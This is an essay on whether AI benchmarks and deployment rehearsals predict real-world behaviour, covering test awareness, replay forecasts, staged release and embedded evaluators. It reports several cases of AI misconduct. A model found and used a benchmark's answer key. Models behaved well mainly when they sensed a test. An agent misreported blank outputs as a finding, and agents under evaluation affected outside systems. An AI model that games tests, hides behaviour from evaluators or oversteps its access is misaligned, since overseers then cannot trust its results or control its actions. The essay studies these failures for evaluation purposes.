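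The API test predicted the chatbots' order on AA-Omniscience very well. The correlation across the seven systems was 0.96, which is what swapping one pair of neighbours in the ranking would give. Chance would produce a match this close only about once in 700 tries. The models' scores were so far apart that shifts of a few points barely changed their order. On MMLU, only about four points separated the best model from the worst, and the shifts were as large as the differences between models. A buyer can therefore put some trust in a wide lead on a benchmark, but not in a narrow one.

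The cause of the gap is still unknown. When Wang and colleagues added publicly available versions of the chatbots' hidden instructions to their API questions, the average size of the gap fell only from 6.5 to 6.4 points. (These figures are larger than 3.4 because they count differences in either direction as positive.) Changing the settings for randomness and reasoning did not reliably remove the gap. The companies might also be running slightly different models behind the two interfaces, which outsiders cannot check.

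The comparison does not test the chatbots in use. It uses multiple-choice questions, which few people ask a chatbot, and none of the questions came from a real user with an unclear request, so the 3.4 points do not include the kind of loss that Bean and colleagues found.

### Tasks from real jobs

Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra lead the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Epoch AI, the research group that runs the index, gave both models and four others tasks from its own employees' work. None of the six met the standard Epoch sets for an employee, as Hong reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026).

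Epoch had published a first round of results in October. Six models tried 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart (2026), *The Epoch Brief*). Assessors marked the work against the requirements they would apply to a colleague. The best two models at the time, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), *We tried to automate Epoch*). Epoch would have rejected the work on every task or sent it back for changes.

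A model that scores 65% may still rarely produce acceptable work if the work must meet every requirement. If a task has ten requirements and the model meets each one 65% of the time, independently, it meets all ten in about 1% of attempts. To meet all ten in half its attempts, it would have to meet each one 93% of the time. The requirements a model misses may also be the hard ones. In one task, GPT-6 Astra planned and ran a small experiment on other AI models, but it gave them so little room to answer that 22% of the runs produced nothing. It then reported those blanks as an important finding about the models, which someone who read only the write-up could easily have believed.

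Epoch's results also include a test that predicted use. The researchers removed a basic charting task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. Removing the task makes sense for tracking progress on unsolved tasks. But if each task is removed once models master it, the remaining tasks will always show models falling short, so a reader who wants to know how much of Epoch's work AI can do has to count the charting task as well.

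The Remote Labor Index uses a stricter rule, giving credit only when human judges find the AI's work at least as good as what a paid professional delivered. Its tasks are freelance projects in areas such as architecture, video and data analysis. When the index first appeared, the best agent completed 2.5% of them. Fable 5 has since reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Part of the rise may come from better scaffolding, the software that gives a model its tools and keeps it working. Even so, a buyer who relied on the original 2.5% would now badly underestimate what agents can do.

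The two scores are useful for different purposes. The 65% is of some use to an office that plans to have staff correct a model's drafts, but one that plans to send out the work unread needs to know the share of tasks that nobody would have to correct.

### When a model can tell that it is being tested

Test awareness is an AI model's ability to distinguish being tested from being used. A model that detects a test may behave differently during it, as a military crew does when generals visit. Diesel engines and ship hulls cannot detect tests. Their results change between test and use because conditions such as heat, load or salt change, and engineers can list those conditions and try to reproduce them.

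The closest case in engineering is the Volkswagen diesel scandal. The cars' software detected official emissions tests and reduced pollution until they were over. Researchers exposed the discrepancy by measuring exhaust on the road. Engineers wrote that software deliberately, but a language model can learn to distinguish tests from ordinary requests without anyone intending it.

The simplest way to look for test awareness is to count how often a model writes that it seems to be in a test. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7 did so in about 9% of transcripts in one of Anthropic's safety evaluations. But a model may recognise a test without mentioning it, so Anthropic also used a tool that turns a model's internal activity into readable text. With this tool, Anthropic found signs of recognition in about 26% of problems from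 SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repairs, and in 16% of cases in a test of destructive coding.

The tool found such signs in fewer than 1% of real conversations from users who had agreed to the research, which suggests it raises few false alarms. A fairer check would compare the repair problems with real programming jobs, because ordinary conversations differ from coding tests in many other ways.

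Neither method shows that the model behaves differently as a result. To find that out, testers give the model the same task in two settings, one that looks like a test and one that looks like ordinary use, and subtract:

difference = rate in test-like settings − rate in settings like ordinary use

They can also change a single clue, such as the wording of the instructions, to see which one the model responds to.

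In March 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had changed its behaviour during a web-research benchmark called BrowseComp. The model noticed that the questions were oddly specific, guessed which benchmark it was taking, found the answer key and used it. Those answers therefore did not measure how well it could research a question.

The other case is an experiment, so it gives better evidence of cause. In work that began in 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research trained models not to scheme, meaning not to pursue aims hidden from their users. Covert behaviour fell, but the models also became more aware of their situation. Suppressing the models' reasoning about being tested increased covert behaviour, and adding such reasoning reduced it. At least part of the good behaviour therefore depended on the models thinking they were being tested.

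More test runs cannot show how a model behaves in ordinary use if those results are averaged with results from test-like settings. Vishwarupe and colleagues prove this with two hypothetical models. One always behaves well in test-like settings and never in ordinary ones, and the other behaves well half the time in both. If a tester mixes the two settings equally, both models average 50%, however many runs the tester adds. More runs also could not reveal the depth error in the Navy's Mark 14 torpedo, because the depth recorder used to test it had the same error.

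A sceptic can object that recognising a test often has no measurable effect on the result. A model that recognises a software repair task as a test still has to repair the software. The percentage of test cases a model recognises is also easy to mistake for the size of the effect. Suppose a model does something harmful in 5% of test cases, and that it recognises 16% of the cases and behaves perfectly in them. If those cases are otherwise typical, its rate without recognition would be 5/84, or about 6%, which is only about one percentage point higher than the test result.

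The objection is a good one for most tests of ability, except those such as BrowseComp where recognising the test leads to the answers. It is weaker for behaviour that a model might hide. The model may have recognised the test in the same cases where it would otherwise have done harm, perhaps because the most tempting scenarios also look the most artificial. The true rate could then be as high as 21% (the 5% plus all of the 16%), or higher if the tool missed some recognition. Determining whether the rate is 6% or 21% requires a direct comparison of the two settings.

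Vishwarupe and colleagues accept part of the objection. They care whether behaviour changes with the setting, whatever the cause, and some changes have nothing to do with noticing a test. The UK AI Security Institute found that changing only whether the user's message was a question produced a 24-point gap on its scale for flattering the user. Vishwarupe and colleagues also point out that some conclusions hold whether or not the model knew it was being tested. If it does something dangerous in a test, it is able to do it. A claim that it does so less than 10% of the time in ordinary use is much easier to undermine.

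### Realism or a clear definition

Researchers disagree about what benchmarks lack most. Some want benchmarks to have tasks, users and settings closer to real life. Becker and colleagues take this view of laboratory programming tasks, and Epoch built its test from its own staff's work for the same reason. Others think the greater problem is that nobody has said exactly what a benchmark is supposed to measure.

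Nguyen (2026) argues in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* that without a reasonably clear definition of intelligence, evaluations split among unconnected tasks and nobody can say what progress on one means for another. People have proposed more than 70 definitions. Nguyen doubts that a single definition is possible and would settle for naming the particular ability in question, such as planning or learning a new skill efficiently.

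There is evidence that realistic questions do not make up for vagueness about what a benchmark should measure. Vishwarupe and colleagues had two trained coders check 16 benchmarks to see what each one scores. None scored whether an answer helps the user check it, including WildBench, which draws on more than a million real conversations. Chatbot Arena, where people compare models' answers, gave at least some credit for four of the eight qualities in the audit. Arena-Hard, built by filtering questions from Chatbot Arena, did so for only one. Since the questions came from the same source, the difference came from how they were selected and how answers were scored.

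Truong and colleagues measure the two qualities separately. They worked with American school social workers who watch lessons and then ask a chatbot for questions to discuss with the teacher. Six of the social workers helped define a good question and list whom a case might involve, such as a child, a teacher or a guardian. The researchers then scored a set of test cases for coverage, the share of those possibilities it includes, and separately for how closely its content and style match what social workers write. Without the list, nobody would notice if a set sounded exactly like a social worker but never mentioned a guardian.

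Poor documentation makes both qualities hard to judge. When Epoch reviewed eight benchmarks in October, it graded one as verified and three as flawed. The other four did not provide enough information for a verdict.

A clear definition of what is being tested has to come before recruiting people for the test, and it costs much less. "The model's answer includes the right condition" and "a worried person ends up knowing the right condition" are different claims, and writing down the second makes it clear that the test needs people. They still have to be recruited, however. The developers in METR's 2025 trial worked about 490 hours, and their pay alone came to about $74,000, for one result about tools that most programmers soon replaced. METR's second trial had an equally precise measure but ran short of developers willing to work without AI.

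## How to rehearse the deployment of an AI model

A company that wants to know how an AI model will do in its own service can try it there before release, on real work and with safeguards in case something goes wrong. Such a deployment rehearsal has to cover more than the model. Vishwarupe and colleagues write the behaviour of a deployed system as

B = f(M, S, C)

where M is the model, S is the software around it, such as its instructions, memory and tools, and C is the context, meaning the users, the task and whoever oversees the work. Most benchmarks hold S fixed and leave C out. In a rehearsal, all three should be as close as possible to what they will be after release.

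### The procedure

The table gives nine steps in order, with a difficulty from the military trials that each step answers and its main cost.

| Step | Difficulty in military trials | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Write down the laboratory prediction | Millennium Challenge's planners counted almost any outcome as success | An hour or two, and the risk of looking wrong |
| 2. Sample tasks at random from real use | The Army left unready equipment out of its final day at Yuma in 2020 | Work to protect customers' privacy |
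| 3. Use ordinary users, real tools and realistic time limits | Most participants at Yuma were scientists | Slower work, and staff to prevent harm |
| 4. Add an opposing team that is free to try anything | Millennium Challenge's controllers restricted the enemy | Several people's time |
| 5. Define failure and human intervention in advance | The Navy's average time between interventions changes threefold with the definition | Arguments before the trial |
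| 6. Log enough to find causes | A soldier and a drone maker disagreed about a 30-second video delay | Storage, and many hours of reading |
| 7. Keep developers out of the room, then debrief them | Helsing's engineers attended the HX-2's successful trial in Lithuania "in force" | Repeated failures that a developer could have fixed in minutes |
| 8. Compare the result with the prediction | The Navy published no paired runs from the Pacific | A rerun of the same cases in the laboratory |
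| 9. Repeat after each update | Over 100,000 lines of software changed during 21 flights of the X-62A | Another rehearsal, usually a smaller one |

The fifth step probably needs the most thought. Lin and colleagues propose an "evaluation contract" for anyone who wants to use operational records as evidence. In it, evaluators state which outcome counts, how many opportunities it had to occur, under what conditions, and what they will compare the system with. The researchers had driverless cars in mind, and American crash records can include several reports of the same crash. A service desk has the same problem when a customer writes three times about the same sofa.

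### A customer-service agent on 300 real cases

An imaginary furniture shop receives 10,000 customer enquiries a month and wants an AI agent to answer them. The agent can look up orders, change deliveries and issue refunds. Its developers test it on 1,000 old enquiries and predict that it will handle 94% of new ones correctly. The shop records that figure and a separate prediction for each type of enquiry.

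A case counts as a success if the agent settles it correctly within a day, no employee corrects it or takes over, and the customer doesn't write again about the same problem within a week. An employee must approve every refund before it is paid. Approving a refund unchanged doesn't count as a human intervention, but changing or refusing it does. The shop will release the agent for a type of enquiry only if the whole 95% interval for its success rate lies above 80%, which is roughly what the present call centre scored when the same assessors marked a sample of its work.

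The shop gives the agent 300 incoming cases, picked at random over four weeks so that one late container ship doesn't dominate the result. The shop tells these customers that they are dealing with an AI, as it will have to after release.

| Type of enquiry | Predicted success | Successes / cases | 95% interval | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking an order | 97% | 144 / 150 (96%) | 92–98% | Release |
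| Changing an order | 93% | 81 / 90 (90%) | 82–95% | Release |
| Refunds | 88% | 36 / 60 (60%) | 47–71% | Keep with staff |
| All | 94% | 261 / 300 (87%) | 83–90% | |

If the shop had set a single limit for all enquiries, the agent would have passed and the shop would have let it handle refunds. The prediction was too optimistic overall, since 94% lies outside the interval, but refunds accounted for about four-fifths of the shortfall.

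According to the logs, the customer sent a photograph of the damage in 15 of the 24 failed refund cases, and the developers had left enquiries with attachments out of their test. In the other nine, the agent correctly refused a refund but gave in when the customer argued. The developers had missed this because they tested only the agent's first reply. At the debriefing, they immediately recognise that the photographs caused trouble because their software shrinks them so much that the model cannot detect a scratch. They could have fixed this on the first morning, but then the shop would have measured how well the agent works with its developers on hand to fix problems.

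Meanwhile, ten employees from other departments spend two days trying to cheat the agent, and find three ways to get money they are not owed. The shop keeps their attempts out of the 300 cases because nobody knows how often real customers will try such tricks. It fixes all three flaws before testing refunds again. If the repaired agent's true success rate on refunds is 90%, it has about a 70% chance of passing a second rehearsal of 90 refund cases.

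The shop also has to consider rare, serious errors before it releases the agent. In the 240 tracking and order-change cases, the agent never gave one customer's address to another. By the zero-failure formula, the error rate is therefore likely to be at most about 1.2%, which could still mean 100 such errors a month among the 8,000 enquiries of those two types. The shop therefore gives the agent a quarter of these enquiries for six weeks, while employees check its replies. If the agent handles those 3,000 cases without disclosing another customer's address, the upper limit falls to 0.1%, or eight errors a month at full volume, and the shop still has to decide whether that is acceptable.

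### Replaying past conversations

AI companies have begun to use parts of this procedure. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes OpenAI's version, which starts from conversations that people had with an earlier model. The researchers pick conversations at random, remove identifying details, cut each one off after a user's message and have the new model write the next reply. Another model checks the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as lying about the use of a tool. The researchers use the share of bad replies as their forecast, and after release they compare it with the results of the same checks on real conversations.

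This is a laboratory test because no user reads or answers the new reply. But its tasks come from real use, and it produces a written prediction that someone later checks. The team analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. For GPT-5.4, the last of these, they fixed their forecasts before looking at the outcome, although they had improved the method after the model came out.

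OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the forecasts were typically off by a factor of 1.5 across the releases. If the true rate was 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be about 7 or 15 in 100,000. OpenAI's older tests use prompts that earlier models handled badly. Among 13 large changes that both methods covered, replaying predicted the right direction for 12 and the older tests for seven.

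For GPT-5.4, the researchers also compared replaying with a simpler method, which assumed that every rate would stay where it was with the previous model. Replaying was more accurate for only 11 of the 20 behaviours, and its average score was no better. Nine of the 20 rates had changed by a factor of less than 1.5, which favours the assumption of no change. Replaying was more accurate for eight of the other 11, but chance alone would produce a result at least that good about one time in nine. Replaying's advantage over assuming no change is therefore plausible but not yet well established.

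The worst forecast concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. To find the cause of such errors, they replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4, much like a paired run. Any remaining difference had to come from the replay's software and not from a change in what users asked. The software caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect copy of the real environment, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. The team suspects the main fault was a difference in how it ran the model, and it has since corrected that difference.

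Replaying conversations also leaves few clues that a test is under way. The researchers asked GPT-5.2 to classify records as tests or real use. It labelled 5.1% of replayed conversations and 5.4% of real ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of records from traditional evaluations.

Replaying conversations cannot reliably catch failures rarer than about one in 200,000 messages, according to OpenAI. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a million replays, so the company still relies on tests designed to provoke such failures.

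Outsiders can do something similar with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Williams and colleagues found that forecasts from WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private data. OpenAI suggests this is partly because people who agreed to share their chats probably left out the more sensitive ones. Forecasts with that much error are too crude for a release decision, but outsiders could use them to check whether a company's published rate is roughly right.

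### Staged release

In a staged release, a company gives a new model first to its own staff, then to a small share of customers and finally to everyone, stopping if the results are bad. The furniture shop's six weeks are one such stage. The evidence is as realistic as it can be because the model is in use, but any harm is real too, and the company limits it only by limiting the number of people exposed.

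Staff are poor substitutes for customers because, like the "golden crew" Kass warned about, they know what the model does badly and how to word a request. Small stages also tend to miss rare failures. If a serious error happens once in 10,000 conversations, there is about a 90% chance that it won't occur in a stage of 1,000.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the most severe risks may arise while a company uses a model internally, often long before the public gets it. A badly behaved model could, for example, tamper with the training of its successor. If the paper is right, a company should rehearse internal deployment before its staff start using the model.

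OpenAI rehearsed the deployment of GPT-5.5 by using it to replay about 120,000 sessions in which employees had used a coding agent based on GPT-5.4. GPT-5.5 misbehaved more than GPT-5.4 in most categories. This warning is useful before staff start using the model, but OpenAI does not report how GPT-5.5 behaved once they did, so readers cannot tell how accurate the warning was.

### A shop run by Claude

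Anthropic has come closer to a full rehearsal, with much lower stakes. In 2025 it and its partner Andon Labs let a version of its model Claude run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco lunchroom. The agent found suppliers, set prices and dealt with customers, while people stacked the shelves. It lost money in the first phase, partly because employees talked it into selling tungsten cubes well below cost. Anthropic concluded that it "would not hire" the agent.

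Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the second phase. The company switched to newer models, gave the agent better tools, including a record of what it had paid for each item, and added machines in New York and London. Few weeks then ended in a loss. Anthropic thinks one of the most effective changes was making the agent check prices and delivery times before quoting them.

Adding a second agent as a manager helped less. It cut discounts by about 80%, but it tripled refunds and approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. Both agents ran on the same model and shared many weaknesses, so they were like the redundant parts that Butler and Finelli had warned could fail together.

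Anthropic made so many changes at once that nobody can measure what each contributed. Some of the improvement may also have come from the customers, who had begun to tire of pressing the agent for bargains. Any volunteer opposing team has this weakness, so Anthropic gave the agent to a fresh group, reporters at *The Wall Street Journal*, who also found ways to get things free.

The employees' attacks were useful because a test designer would probably not have thought of them. One engineer proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price agreed in advance. Both agents were ready to sign until another employee pointed out that a 1958 American law bans such contracts. Another employee persuaded the agent, without evidence, that a colleague called Mihir had won an election to run the business.

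The agents still needed a lot of human help, some of it to get them out of such situations. Anthropic doesn't report how many times people intervened, though logging the interventions would have taken almost no effort. Project Vend is therefore good evidence about the kinds of failure to expect but poor evidence about how often they happen.

### Outside evaluators inside the companies

OpenAI and Anthropic ran these rehearsals on their own models. The Pentagon has an independent test office because developers want good results. But an outsider who sees only the finished model misses a lot. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, argues that testing the final version could not have caught some of the serious incidents of 2026, because they arose much earlier in development. OpenAI and Anthropic have therefore begun letting outside evaluators work inside their companies.

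Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR, the group that ran the trials with programmers. Anthropic can require narrow redactions to METR's reports but cannot veto them. METR published the first report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on November 5. It covered the speed of Anthropic's research rather than how a model performs in use, so it is mainly a test of whether such access works.

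METR's staff spent eleven weeks on site and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They estimated that scores on Anthropic's version of a combined benchmark index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave values from 1.1 to 2.9. An outsider without access to Anthropic's data could not have made that estimate.

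But readers have to take much of it on trust. METR reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could speed up other developers. METR was free to disclose the redactions and to list the kinds of evidence it could not discuss. On December 4, the chair of a British parliamentary committee asked Anthropic for the full report in confidence, after the company declined an earlier request (Byrne (2026), in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*). Confidential disclosure would let somebody besides METR and Anthropic check the conclusions. The Pentagon's test office similarly gives its secret findings to Congress.

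OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on November 16 with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The terms are narrower. Six people from Apollo will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine the controls on them, including when staff use them (Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026)). Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, according to a statement quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

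*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes Transluce's plan to examine OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception. Transluce's staff will have six weeks from early December and will take no payment. They may study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but may not publish results about it. Transluce will list the access it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

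In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised evaluators "employee-like access", and critics say the new program falls short of that. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four groups seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. Employees "help you find your blind spots", Von Arx said. OpenAI answered that no standards exist yet for such work and that it expects to deepen the relationships. The work has barely started, so outsiders can judge only its terms. Under those terms, the public would learn little about models that only OpenAI's staff use, which is where Apollo sees the most danger.

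### Realism against containment

Rehearsing a deployment safely is fairly easy for a chatbot that only writes text, but harder for an agent that edits files, sends messages and uses other companies' services. Williams and colleagues explain that testers often cannot recreate the outside world the agent will act on, but connecting an unreleased model to live systems can cause the harm the rehearsal was meant to predict.

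In 2026, agents under evaluation at both OpenAI and Anthropic affected systems outside the companies. Both companies then removed live internet access from some of their evaluations. This was reasonable, because the owners of those systems had never agreed to take part in a test.

But the tests became less realistic. The live internet is full of pages that have moved, services that time out, forms that reject a valid address, and text written to mislead an agent. A sealed copy contains only the difficulties that someone thought to include, like the simulated drone-boat network in which every message arrives. Testers also can't see what an agent does when a real obstacle blocks its goal, which is one of the main things they need to know. And a sealed environment may contain more signs that it is a test.

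OpenAI's partial solution is to have a second model simulate the tools. When the agent tries to run a command or contact a service, the second model writes the reply. It did this badly on its own, so the researchers gave it the original session, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a collection of past tool replies, and read-only access to network services. They then showed a judge model one real and one simulated session and asked which was real. The judge picked the simulated session as the real one 11.6% of the time before these additions and 49.5% afterwards, where 50% would mean that it could not tell them apart.

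This is impressive, but the judge may miss differences that would change what an agent does. The researchers had also tuned the simulator against a similar judge. The larger weakness, which they acknowledge, is that the original session helps less when the new model takes a very different path from the old one. A new and dangerous behaviour is likely to involve such a path, so the simulation may be least accurate for the behaviours it is most important to predict.

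Testers can also run the agent in the real world and restrict only the actions that nobody can undo. Project Vend's agent dealt with real customers and suppliers, but it could not pay for anything itself, so a person saw every purchase first. The furniture shop did the same with refunds. Such limits reduce what a rehearsal can show, as the separation rule did in the X-62A's dogfights. If the agent never controls the money, the rehearsal can't show that it can be trusted with it. If the shop later drops the approvals, it will be running a system that nobody has rehearsed, so it should treat the change as an update.

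### Where the military comparison fails

Diesel engines of the same type differ slightly, so the Navy would learn something by testing several. Copies of an AI model are identical, although their answers can vary from run to run, so the furniture shop's results on its 300 cases apply to every copy it will ever run. The drawback is that the copies also share weaknesses, as drones with shared software do. If a customer finds a trick and posts it online, others can use it too, which can cost the shop far more than one bad refund.

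Records are also much easier to collect. Nobody logged the radio signals around most of the HX-2 drones that failed in Ukraine, but a company can keep every word that an agent reads or writes. The hard part is finding the important cases among millions. OpenAI uses AI judges to find conversations in which the user's mood gets worse, check whether the chatbot did something wrong to cause it, and group the results by theme. This can reveal problems that nobody had defined in advance, but it will miss users who are happy with a wrong answer.

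Armies keep equipment for decades, but an AI model's maker may replace it every four months, and a four-week rehearsal would take up nearly a quarter of that time. The shop can save time by replaying its 300 logged cases overnight with each new version and testing that version on fewer live cases. The paired-run correction then combines the two sets of results, provided the replay predicts which individual cases will fail.

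A torpedo has one job, but people use a general model for whatever they think of. When a new model can do more than older ones, users will start asking for tasks that don't appear in any sample of past conversations. Williams and colleagues therefore warn against relying on their results after a large change in a model's capabilities. A company can reduce the problem by releasing an agent for a short list of tasks, as the furniture shop did, and rehearsing each addition to the list.

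Finally, a model, unlike a torpedo, may detect that it is being tested. Real customers with real complaints give it few clues, but the employee who approves each refund could be one if the agent can detect the checks. For the first weeks after release, the shop should therefore keep the same assessors and the same definition of failure, and look most closely at cases where employees no longer approve the refund.
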